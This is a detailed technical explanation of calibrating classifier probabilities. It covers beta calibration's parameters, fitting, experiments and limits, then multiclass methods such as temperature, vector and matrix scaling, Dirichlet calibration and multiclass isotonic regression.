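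Many other pairs of distributions give the same map. With parameters of 5.5 and 5 for the positives and 5 and 5.5 for the negatives, nearly all the scores lie around the middle. With 0.6 and 0.1 for the positives and 0.1 and 0.6 for the negatives, they cluster near 0 and 1. In both cases a = b = 0.5 and c = 0. The scores need not follow beta distributions, because multiplying both densities by the same function of s leaves their ratio unchanged, apart from a constant that c absorbs. Kull and colleagues found that, for random forests on two datasets, beta distributions fitted to the scores of the negative cases matched them poorly, but the resulting probabilities were close to those from beta calibration.

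Conversely, every map with positive a and b comes from some pair of beta distributions. Set α₀ = 1, α₁ = 1 + a, β₁ = M and β₀ = M + b. This gives the right a and b for every positive M. As M grows from nearly 0 to very large values, B(α₁, β₁)/B(α₀, β₀) falls continuously from infinity to 0, so at some M it equals e^(−c). (Both 2017 papers get one of these limits wrong, but the conclusion stands.)

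One could estimate the two distributions first and compute a, b and c from them. Kull and colleagues tried this for comparison, and on a small dataset of glass samples the resulting curve turned downwards at high scores. They recommend fitting the map directly, since only the ratio of the distributions affects the result.

### What the three parameters do

On the log-odds scale the map is a sum of three terms:

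ln(g/(1−g)) = a ln s − b ln(1−s) + c.

When a = b, the map raises the odds to the power a and multiplies them by e^c. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. With a = 0.5 and c = 0, the new odds are √9 = 3, which correspond to a probability of 0.75. The table gives the output for five scores under different settings.

| a, b, c | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
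| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1, 1, 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Values of a and b below 1 correct overconfidence by pulling the scores towards the middle, and values above 1 correct underconfidence. The second and third rows are inverses of each other. In general, when a = b, the map with parameters 1/a, 1/a and −c/a undoes the original map.

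The parameter c multiplies all the odds by the same factor, e^c. In the fourth row it doubles them, because e^0.69 ≈ 2. A classifier needs this correction if the odds of a positive double after training while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

The last two rows show the asymmetry. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the map hardly changes scores near 0 but lowers high scores a lot, which suits a classifier that is overconfident only about positives. It also moves the midpoint, the score that becomes 0.5, up to 0.62. To place the midpoint at a chosen score m, set c = b ln(1−m) − a ln m. For m = 0.5 this gives c = 0.35, the value used in the last row.

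Differentiating the log-odds of the output with respect to the log-odds of the score gives a slope of

a(1−s) + bs.

The slope is therefore close to a for scores near 0, close to b for scores near 1, and halfway between a and b at 0.5. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the map as two nearly straight lines joined by a bend at 0.5, and illustrates it with a = 0.3 and b = 1.4. The slope always stays between a and b, so if both are positive, a beta map never turns downwards, unlike the parabola in quadratic scaling.

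### Leaving a calibrated classifier alone

The first row of the table, a = b = 1 and c = 0, is the identity map, so beta calibration can leave scores nearly unchanged when they are already calibrated. Platt scaling applied to raw probabilities cannot produce the identity map. In the earlier example of a calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores, it raises the average log loss from 0.500 to 0.505, and more calibration data does not remove the increase.

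Beta calibration also increases expected log loss when the classifier didn't need recalibrating, because it still has to estimate three parameters. In large samples the increase is about 3/(2n), where n is the number of calibration cases, or 0.0015 for 1,000 cases.

Kull and colleagues tested a naive Bayes classifier on a dataset of 990 vowel sounds, where its probabilities were already quite well calibrated. Beta calibration learned a map close to the identity, while Platt scaling worsened both the log loss and the Brier score. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) uses beta calibration to correct the forecast probability that a quantity will exceed a threshold, partly because the method can leave good forecasts unchanged and avoids the steps of isotonic regression.

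### Undoing double counting in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes treats features as independent, so it counts the same evidence twice if two features carry the same information. Suppose that the classes are equally common and a single feature x is a calibrated probability. If the dataset contains k copies of it, naive Bayes outputs

s = x^k / (x^k + (1−x)^k).

With x = 0.75 and two copies, s = 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9. With k copies, the odds of s are the odds of x raised to the power k, so taking the k-th root of the odds of s recovers the odds of x. The beta map does this with a = b = 1/k and c = 0. For two copies, a = b = 0.5 turns 0.9 back into 0.75.

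The classes are rarely equally common, and when they aren't, c is needed as well. Let r be the odds of a positive before any evidence, such as 1/9 when 10% of the cases are positive. If naive Bayes counts the same evidence k times, the correction is a = b = 1/k and c = (1 − 1/k) ln r. In the example, a true probability of 0.75 means odds of 3, so the evidence multiplied the prior odds of 1/9 by 27. Counting it twice gives odds of 1/9 × 27 × 27 = 81, or a probability of 0.988. The map takes the square root, 9, and multiplies it by e^c = 1/3, which restores the true odds of 3.

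Real features overlap only partly, and the degree of overlap varies from case to case, so the correction is at best right on average. The direction of the error is still the same. Kull and colleagues suggest that boosting can overweight features in a similar way.

### Fitting the parameters

Since the log-odds of the output are linear in a, b and c, ordinary logistic regression can fit them:

1. For every calibration case, compute u = ln s and v = −ln(1−s).
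2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from u and v. The coefficient of u is a, the coefficient of v is b, and the intercept is c.
3. For a new score s, output g(s) with these values.

As in Platt scaling, the fit minimises the log loss on the calibration set. Scikit-learn's logistic regression penalises large coefficients by default, which pulls a and b towards 0 rather than the neutral value of 1, so it is best to turn the penalty off. According to Kull and colleagues, fitting three parameters can take slightly longer than Platt scaling, but both usually take a tiny fraction of the time needed to train the classifier.

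If a and b must be equal, the formula becomes

a ln s − a ln(1−s) + c = a ln(s/(1−s)) + c,

which is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds, with α = a and β = c. The two methods give the same output for every choice of parameters, so the best fit is also the same. Psychologists had used the version with a = b since the 1970s under the name "linear in log-odds", but Kull and colleagues complain that nobody had justified it.

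On the six cases of the earlier examples, beta calibration gives the same answer as Platt scaling on the log-odds, with a = b ≈ 1.5 and c = 0, because the cases are symmetric. Replacing every score s with 1 − s and swapping the labels gives the same six cases, so the data give no reason to fit different slopes at the two ends.

The manual for Silva Filho and Kull's (2017) R package, *Beta Calibration*, lists three versions of the method. One fits all three parameters, another sets a = b and fits the midpoint, and the third fits a and b separately but fixes the midpoint at 0.5. The third is useful when 0.5 is already the right boundary between the classes and only the confidence on either side needs correction.

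The fit can produce a negative value for a or b. With a = 1 and b = −0.2, for example, the map rises until s = 0.83 and then falls, reversing the order of the highest scores. Kull and colleagues never got a negative coefficient in their experiments. If one occurs, they recommend fixing it at 0 and refitting the others, or using software that forbids negative values. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting the logarithms of a and b, which keeps both positive.

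Negative values are most likely when few scores lie at one end. If a classifier for a rare disease gives nearly all cases scores below 0.1, v is close to 0 for those cases, and the estimate of b depends on a handful of high scores.

The second problem is that a score of exactly 0 or 1 makes one of the logarithms infinite. Such scores are common with random forests, which output 0 or 1 when all the trees agree. The R function *beta_predict* (2019) replaces them with 10⁻¹⁶ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, which avoids the error message but can distort the fit. With this replacement, v is about 37 for a score of 1, compared with 4.6 for a score of 0.99. If one calibration case with a score of 1 turns out to be negative, its log loss at b = 1 is about 37, as much as 120 cases with a log loss of 0.3 each. Fitting then lowers b to reduce this one loss, which changes the probabilities for all the other high scores.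 Restricting scores to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 instead limits v to about 9 and weakens the effect.

For classifiers whose scores are not probabilities, such as support vector machines, Kull and colleagues first pass the score x through the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The log-odds of the result are x, so beta calibration with a = b is then the same as Platt's original method.

### The experiments of 2017

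The conference paper tested the method on naive Bayes and two versions of AdaBoost. The journal article added logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and a small neural network, for a total of seven classifiers. Both used the same 41 public datasets from the UCI repository, each with between 96 and 101,500 cases. In datasets with more than two classes, the largest became the positive class and the others were merged into the negative class.

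Kull and colleagues split each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this ten times with new splits. Within each training set, they fitted the calibration maps by threefold cross-validation, kept all three models and averaged their calibrated outputs. They then ranked the methods on each dataset and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain.

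The clearest results were for the original version of AdaBoost, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. The table shows its log loss on five of the datasets.

| Dataset (cases) | Uncalibrated | Beta | Isotonic | Platt on raw probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar (208) | 0.941 | 0.404 | 0.486 | 0.440 |
| Heart disease (270) | 0.570 | 0.427 | 0.557 | 0.443 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.256 | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.107 |
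| Waveform (5,000) | 0.253 | 0.252 | 0.264 | 0.271 |
| Landsat (6,435) | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| Average rank over all 41 | 3.20 | 1.27 | 3.12 | 2.41 |

Beta calibration had the lowest log loss on 32 of the 41 datasets. Platt scaling did worse than no calibration on 14 datasets, including Waveform and Landsat, while beta calibration did worse on only one, by less than 0.001.

No other method was significantly better than beta calibration for any of the seven classifiers. On log loss, beta calibration was significantly better than all the others for naive Bayes, the original AdaBoost, logistic regression and the neural network. On Brier score, it was significantly better than Platt scaling for those four, but about as good as isotonic regression. Platt scaling did about as well as beta calibration for support vector machines and the second version of AdaBoost, whose scores lie too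 close to the middle.

However, this comparison overstates the benefit of the third parameter. The tests applied Platt scaling to the raw probabilities, so part of its disadvantage came from the scale. A fairer comparison is with the a = b version of beta calibration, which is Platt scaling on log-odds. This difference in scale is why recent tests, such as the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, treat the two kinds of Platt scaling as separate methods. In the conference paper, the full version had a better average rank on log loss than the a = b version for all three classifiers. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the paper claims only that the full version was the best or not significantly worse than the best in every setting.

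Kull and colleagues also checked whether dataset size affected the rankings. For isotonic regression, the correlation between size and rank on log loss was negative for all seven classifiers, reaching −0.56 for the neural network, so it did relatively better on larger datasets. For beta calibration, the correlations lay between −0.27 and 0.19, and chance alone could produce correlations of that size with 41 datasets. Kull and colleagues conclude that beta calibration works regardless of size, and recommend it over isotonic regression for small datasets. But only three of the 41 datasets had more than 10,000 cases, so the experiments provide little evidence about very large ones, where isotonic regression should do best.

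In newer tests, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found that beta calibration lowered the log loss in 67.1% of cases and Platt scaling lowered it in 49.8%.

### A test for miscalibration

A fitted map close to the identity suggests that the classifier was already calibrated. Kull and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. Its statistic is the area A between the fitted curve and the diagonal:

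A = ∫ |g(s) − s| ds, from s = 0 to s = 1.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an area above 0, because the calibration labels vary by chance. The usual size of this area was estimated by simulation. Each of a million runs took n scores evenly spaced between 0 and 1, drew each label with the probability given by its score, fitted the map and measured the area. The areas closely followed a gamma distribution with shape 4.84 and scale 1/√(91n), except for very small n.

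For 1,000 cases, this distribution has a mean of 0.016, and only 5% of calibrated classifiers would have an area above about 0.03. The map that turns 0.9 into 0.75 has an area of 0.097, so a fitted map of that shape would be clear evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 cases, the 5% limit falls to about 0.009.

In the experiments, the test was applied to all the classifiers except the random forests and the boosted ones. When the p-value was above 0.135, beta calibration lowered the log loss only slightly more than half the time. The share of cases in which it helped rose steadily as the p-value fell. The test is therefore a quick way to decide whether recalibration is worth doing.

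The test may mislead in two ways. It may miss miscalibration that no beta map can follow, because the best beta map may then lie near the diagonal although the true curve does not, as the authors acknowledge. It may also raise more false alarms than its p-values imply, because the simulated scores were evenly spread and real ones seldom are. If most scores lie near 0, the data hardly determine the upper part of the fitted curve, which can lie far from the diagonal by chance.

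### What beta calibration cannot correct

A beta map can cross the diagonal at most twice between 0 and 1, because the difference between its log-odds and those of the score switches between rising and falling at most once. Silva Filho and colleagues tested a neural network that was underconfident for scores below 0.1 and above 0.65, and mostly overconfident in between. The true curve for such a classifier crosses the diagonal about three times, so no beta map can match it everywhere. Beta calibration still improved calibration at high scores, while Platt scaling on the raw probabilities made it worse in several regions.

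They also tested a deliberately overconfident logistic model on artificial data in which each class's scores came from a mixture of two normal distributions. Platt scaling hardly helped. Beta calibration corrected more of the error than Platt scaling for scores below 0.5, but little of the error for scores above 0.5.

Beta calibration is also restricted because its bend is fixed at a score of 0.5. The 2022 paper on the fit-on-the-test view studied this with CIFAR-5m, a collection of more than five million artificial images that resemble the photographs in CIFAR-10. A million held-out images were enough to estimate a neural network's true calibration curve almost exactly. For a network that separated cats from everything else, the curve on the log-odds scale did consist mainly of two straight lines, but they didn't meet at a score of 0.5, so beta calibration matched neither line.

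Its probabilities on the cat task were off by 0.015, averaged over three networks with 5,000 calibration images each. This put it twelfth of 15 methods, behind Platt scaling (0.007) and isotonic regression (0.009). The best method, off by 0.005, also used straight lines on the log-odds scale but learned from the data where they meet.

The same paper found the opposite when it used the methods to measure the small errors that remained after recalibration. Beta calibration came within 0.0076 of the true curve on average, compared with 0.0084 for Platt scaling and 0.0092 for isotonic regression. One would expect this from a family that contains the identity. It works well if the true curve is a mild distortion of the diagonal, but a complicated curve calls for a more flexible method and enough data to fit it.

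Beta calibration cannot add information about individual cases, whatever the values of a, b and c. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) notes that strictly increasing maps such as beta calibration preserve the classifier's ranking, so the refinement loss stays the same.

A monotone map can't correct the order of cases that the classifier ranks wrongly, for example when patients with scores of 0.7 are ill more often than those with 0.8. This restriction is usually sensible, because such a reversal in a small calibration set is more often noise than a real pattern.

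Beta calibration is designed for two classes. With more than two, one can fit a separate map for each class against all the others, or use Dirichlet calibration, which replaces the two beta distributions with one Dirichlet distribution per class.

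## How are probabilities over many classes recalibrated?

With two classes, a single number describes the forecast, so a calibration map is a curve. With K classes, the forecast is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1, and the map must turn every such list into another one. As K grows, the calibration data soon become too sparse to cover the possible forecasts. If a classifier could output only multiples of 0.1, there would be 11 possible forecasts for two classes, 66 for three and 92,378 for ten. The image experiments below mostly use about 5,000 calibration cases, so with ten classes nearly all of the possible forecasts would have no cases. With 100 classes, 5,000 images include only about 50 of each class.

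Lists of probabilities also have no natural order, which isotonic regression needs. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is neither higher nor lower than (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). Silva Filho and colleagues conclude that methods based on ranking have to approximate the problem by comparing two classes at a time, or one class with all the others.

### One class against the rest

The one-versus-rest approach replaces the problem with K two-class problems. For each class k, one fits a map g_k with p_k as the score, counting a case as positive if it belongs to class k. Any two-class method will do, including beta calibration. The K outputs for a new case rarely add up to 1, so one divides each by their sum:

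new p_k = g_k(p_k) / (g_1(p_1) + … + g_K(p_K)).

Each map's output depends only on the probability of one class, regardless of how the rest is divided among the others. Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, compare the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The map for the first class gives the same output for both, although their uncertainty is quite different.

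This can leave large errors in place. In the earlier table of 40 cases in four groups, the probabilities for each class were already calibrated when considered separately, so the ideal map for every class is the identity. One-versus-rest recalibration would therefore change nothing, although the ten cases with the forecast (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) belonged to the three classes in shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

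Dividing by the sum can also undo what the maps achieved. Suppose that a classifier gives only two forecasts, equally often, and that every map is perfect:

| Forecast | True shares | Outputs of the maps | Sum | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.67, 0.22, 0.11 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.55, 0.09, 0.36 |

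Each class was calibrated separately before the division, but none is calibrated after it. The division is not always harmful, since it moved the first class closer to its true share and made the other two only slightly worse.

Normalisation does more damage when there are many classes. Suppose that the maps correctly give the top class 0.9 but give each of the other 999 classes 0.0005, because a map fitted to a few dozen positives can't distinguish between tiny probabilities. The outputs add up to 1.4, so dividing by their sum lowers the top probability to 0.64. This may be one reason why four of the five one-versus-rest methods that Berta and colleagues tried in *CalArena* made forecasts worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One-versus-rest recalibration can work well with fewer classes. In Resin's comparison of image classifiers, a smoothed isotonic regression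 followed by normalisation improved calibration without reducing the classifiers' ability to separate the classes.

### Temperature scaling

Other methods treat the whole list at once. They build on the softmax function, with which most neural networks turn K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, into probabilities:

softmax(z)_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because it cancels in the fraction. The logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a number that is the same for every class, so they can replace the logits when a classifier outputs only probabilities.

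Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T. In terms of probabilities,

g(p)_k = p_k^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T)).

Take the forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and T = 2. The exponent is 1/2, so we take square roots, which gives 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. These add up to 1.600, and dividing by that gives (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). Other temperatures give:

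| T | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the classes rank by probability, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

Fitting T means minimising the log loss on the calibration set. As in Platt scaling, the loss has no false minima if α = 1/T is the parameter, and the software by Berta and colleagues finds the best α by repeatedly halving an interval in which the slope changes sign. If the top class is right in every calibration case, the loss keeps falling as α grows, so the software slightly smooths the predicted probabilities to keep α finite. In their paper on structured matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues found that the original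 software of Guo and colleagues often failed to converge. On average over 1,365 experiments, it raised the log loss by 0.028, while a correct implementation of the same method lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the error.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it cannot treat classes differently. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, examined a neural network trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject the calibration of its top-class probabilities. But the probabilities for two of the ten classes were systematically wrong in opposite directions, and the same test firmly rejected classwise calibration.

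### Vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues also proposed two larger maps. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and its own constant. Matrix scaling goes further and lets the new score of each class depend on the old scores of all the classes. On log-probabilities, all three maps have the form

g(p) = softmax(W ln p + b),

where W is a K × K table of weights and b is a list of K constants. Written out, the score of class i before the softmax is w_i1 ln p₁ + … + w_iK ln p_K + b_i.

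| Map | Allowed W and b | Parameters | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1/T on the diagonal of W, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | Any diagonal W, any b | 2K | 6 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | Any W, any b | K(K + 1) | 12 | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Some of these parameters are redundant because adding the same constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. A full matrix has K² − 1 non-redundant parameters, or three when there are two classes, as in beta calibration.

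The constants in b change how common each class is in the forecasts. With W left as the identity and b = (ln 0.5, 0, 0), the map halves the probability of the first class and then rescales all three to sum to 1, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.54, 0.31, 0.15). The off-diagonal weights in W correct confusions between particular classes. In an example from Kull and colleagues, the map fitted to a network that reads house numbers had a weight of 0.63 that raised the probability of class 2 whenever the network gave class 8 a high probability, which removed 26 confusions between the two.

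*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes matrix scaling as a logistic regression with the network's logits as inputs. Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities, since the softmax discards any constant shared by all the logits. Across 14 networks, Kull and colleagues found that a penalised matrix fitted to logits had a lower log loss than one fitted to log-probabilities in 11 cases. The average difference was below 1%, whereas recalibration itself cut the loss by over 30%. The extra information can also do harm. On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling of raw logits never improved on the uncalibrated forecasts, while vector scaling of log-probabilities worked. Vector scaling uses a different multiplier for each class, so the shared constant no longer cancels and changes the recalibrated forecast, even though it had no effect on the original one.

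### Dirichlet calibration

Kull and colleagues derived the full matrix map in the same way as beta calibration. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution from one probability to a list of K probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that the forecasts for cases of class i follow a Dirichlet distribution with positive parameters α_i1, …, α_iK. Its density is

f_i(p) = p₁^(α_i1 − 1) × … × p_K^(α_iK − 1) / B_i,

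where the constant B_i makes the total probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class i given the forecast p is proportional to π_i f_i(p), where π_i is the share of class i among all cases. Taking logarithms,

ln(π_i f_i(p)) = (α_i1 − 1) ln p₁ + … + (α_iK − 1) ln p_K + ln π_i − ln B_i.

This is linear in the log-probabilities, with weights w_ij = α_ij − 1 and constants b_i = ln π_i − ln B_i. The softmax turns these K logarithms into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the calibration map is softmax(W ln p + b).

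With two classes and p = (s, 1 − s), the log-odds of the first class are the difference between the two scores:

(α₁₁ − α₂₁) ln s − (α₂₂ − α₁₂) ln(1 − s) + b₁ − b₂.

This is the beta map, with a = α₁₁ − α₂₁, b = α₂₂ − α₁₂ and c = b₁ − b₂.

Temperature scaling is the special case in which all classes are equally common, α_ii = 1 + 1/T, and every other parameter is 1. The weights are then 1/T on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the constants are all equal, so they cancel. For example, with three classes and T = 2, the forecasts for cases of class 1 would follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1.5, 1 and 1. As with beta calibration, the forecasts need not follow these distributions.

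The extra parameters are useful, for example, in correcting naive Bayes for double counting. With many classes, the correction uses weights of 1/k on the diagonal and constants b_i = (1 − 1/k) ln π_i. Vector scaling includes such constants, but temperature scaling doesn't, so it can make this correction only when the classes are equally common and the constants cancel.

Kull and colleagues tested Dirichlet calibration, with a simple penalty on large parameters, on 21 datasets with 11 kinds of classifier. It had the best average rank on log loss, 2.25, among seven options that included no calibration. One-versus-rest beta calibration came next with 2.92, while one-versus-rest isotonic regression had 4.48 and temperature scaling 4.61. Dirichlet calibration did best by far on naive Bayes, but one-versus-rest beta calibration was clearly better on random forests, with an average rank of 1.9 against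 4.2.

However, the comparison with temperature scaling is unreliable. For naive Bayes, temperature scaling had exactly the same log loss as no calibration on nine of the 20 datasets listed. On one of these nine, which has ten classes of yeast proteins, the log loss was 5.10. A very high temperature would have given every class a probability near 0.1 and a log loss of about ln 10 = 2.30, so the software evidently failed to fit the temperature.

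### Why large maps overfit, and what penalties do

A full matrix has too many parameters for a typical calibration set. In large samples, fitting a map increases the expected log loss by about d/(2n), where d is the number of non-redundant parameters and n the number of calibration cases. With 5,000 cases, the increase is 0.0001 for temperature scaling and about 0.01 for a full matrix with ten classes. With 100 classes, the matrix has 9,999 such parameters, twice as many as there are cases, and the approximation breaks down. The fitted map can then classify every calibration case correctly, and the log loss on those cases keeps falling as the weights grow. The map then gives probabilities very close to 0 and 1, so each mistake on a new case produces a very large log loss.

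Guo and colleagues concluded that maps with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small calibration set even with a penalty on large weights. Kull and colleagues disagreed, and used a penalty that leaves the diagonal free:

average log loss + λ × (mean of w_ij² off the diagonal) + μ × (mean of b_i²).

Cross-validation within the calibration set determines λ and μ. The idea is that each class may need its own multiplier, but most pairs of classes don't interact.

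Kull and colleagues tried this on 14 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. Matrix scaling of logits with the penalty had the best average rank on log loss among six options, 1.64, compared with 3.14 for vector scaling and 3.5 for temperature scaling. To check whether the off-diagonal weights mattered, they set them to zero after fitting. The log loss hardly changed in six cases and became significantly worse in the other eight. They retrained seven of those eight networks on two more splits of the data, and matrix scaling beat vector scaling every time.

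Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes what the penalty pulls towards. It applies temperature scaling first and then fits a matrix map to the result. The weights on the diagonal are 1 + v_i, those off the diagonal are m_ij, and the constants are b_i. The fit minimises

average log loss + (K/n) × (Σ v_i² + Σ b_i²) + (K(K − 1)/n) × Σ m_ij².

If the penalties are strong enough to force all v, m and b to zero, only temperature scaling remains. The method therefore behaves almost like temperature scaling when there are few calibration cases, and moves towards a full matrix as the number of cases grows. For 5,000 cases and ten classes, the factors in front of the sums are 0.002 for v and b and 0.018 for m. For 100 classes they are 0.02 and 1.98, so it takes much stronger evidence to move the off-diagonal weights away from zero.

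The penalty of Kull and colleagues does the opposite. It averages over all K(K − 1) weights, so each weight is penalized less as the number of classes grows, unless cross-validation raises λ. Berta and colleagues searched for good settings on 33 datasets and found that penalties that grew with the number of parameters generally did better. They kept the simple formula above because the best settings did not beat it on 32 other datasets.

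Their main test used seven kinds of model on 65 tabular datasets, with three splits of each dataset, for a total of 1,365 experiments. The table shows the average change in each score after recalibration, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0148 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0032 | −0.0053 |
| Vector scaling, structured penalty | −0.0034 | −0.0174 |
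| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0018 | +0.0642 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0023 | −0.0089 |
| Matrix scaling, structured penalty | −0.0046 | −0.0210 |

Without a penalty, matrix scaling made the log loss worse on almost half the datasets. With the structured penalty, it beat every other method by a statistically significant margin, and it also came first on average in the many-class part of *CalArena*. One weakness of the set-up is that the calibration cases had also been used to choose each model's settings and, for most models, when to stop training.

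The results for images show how much depends on the number of classes. These are changes in log loss for DenseNet, a modern type of network, and LeNet, a small design from the 1990s:

| Network and dataset | Temperature | Vector, no penalty | Vector, structured | Matrix, no penalty | Dirichlet | Matrix, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | −0.206 | −0.206 | −0.208 | −0.203 | −0.206 | −0.209 |
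| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | −0.961 | −0.958 | −0.967 | +28.982 | +1.075 | −0.970 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | −0.134 | −0.266 | −0.219 | +8.204 | +0.166 | −0.273 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | −0.035 | +0.007 | −0.037 | not fitted | not fitted | not fitted |

For DenseNet, temperature scaling achieves nearly all the possible gain, and the larger maps add at most 0.01. For LeNet on CIFAR-100, correcting the classes separately doubles the gain. The structured penalty on vector scaling was too strong there, since the version without a penalty did better. On ImageNet, a full matrix would need over a million parameters, so Berta and colleagues fitted only the smaller maps.

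The figures for Dirichlet calibration make it look worse than it is. To save time, Berta and colleagues fixed its penalties at 0.001, although its inventors recommend tuning them for each dataset. With tuning, Kull and colleagues found that it did about as well as temperature scaling for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, with a log loss of 1.059 compared with 1.057, and 2.017 without calibration. Structured matrix scaling needs no tuning and takes about a seventieth of the time to fit.

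### Isotonic regression for many classes

To extend isotonic regression to many classes, one has to decide what a map that "never falls" means for a list of probabilities.

Arad and Rosset assume that a classifier is miscalibrated in the same way for every class, so the classes can be pooled. Each calibration case supplies a probability and a yes-or-no outcome for each class, so 5,000 images with 100 classes give 500,000 pairs for fitting a single non-decreasing step function. Because all classes share this function, it can't reverse the order of two classes. Earlier researchers had fitted such a function and then divided the recalibrated probabilities by their sum so that they added up to 1. Arad and Rosset instead choose the step function that has the lowest log loss after the division. This problem isn't convex, so the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm can't solve it. They start from that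 algorithm's step function and improve it with many small random changes, which took about 15 minutes on ImageNet.

Their other method recalibrates running totals of the sorted probabilities. Suppose the forecast is (0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1) and the case belongs to the third class. Sorted from the highest, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the top one, two and three classes have totals of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The outcome for each total is 1 if it includes the true class and 0 if not, which gives 0, 1 and 1 here. The method fits these outcomes with a function G of the total and the number of classes, and G never falls when either rises. The new probability of the class ranked third, which had 0.2, is then G(0.9, 3) − G(0.7, 2). The new probability of one class can therefore depend on the probabilities of the others, but the method can reverse the order of classes.

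Arad and Rosset compared eight options on 75 models for seven image and text datasets. The pooled method that allows for the division had the best average rank on log loss for five of the seven. Temperature scaling ranked best on a dataset of food photographs, and matrix scaling without a penalty ranked best on Yelp reviews, where each class had plenty of calibration cases. The method with running totals often had the lowest top-class calibration error but did poorly on log loss, which they attribute to probabilities near zero. It also took two hours on ImageNet. They claim the best results so far, but they compared only weaker competitors and left out Dirichlet calibration and structured matrix scaling.

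Bao, Eshraghi and Wang (2026), in *Brenier Isotonic Regression*, make no assumption that the classes behave alike. They require "cyclic monotonicity", a condition on the whole list. For two cases with forecasts p and p′ and recalibrated lists q and q′, it says that

(p₁ − p₁′)(q₁ − q₁′) + … + (p_K − p_K′)(q_K − q_K′) ≥ 0.

If the forecast changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), for example, the recalibrated probability of class 1 minus that of class 3 must not decrease. Cyclic monotonicity extends this condition from pairs of cases to cycles of any length. A stricter rule, that no output may fall when any input rises, would exclude even the softmax, because raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of the others.

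To fit the map, Bao and colleagues choose a number of output lists, such as 30, and assign an equal share of the calibration cases to each, making the total squared distance between forecasts and outputs as small as possible. They then move the lists closer to the labels, and repeat both steps. The result resembles histogram binning with bins whose shapes depend on the data. When the forecast is a single number and there are as many output values as cases, the method is the same as ordinary isotonic regression.

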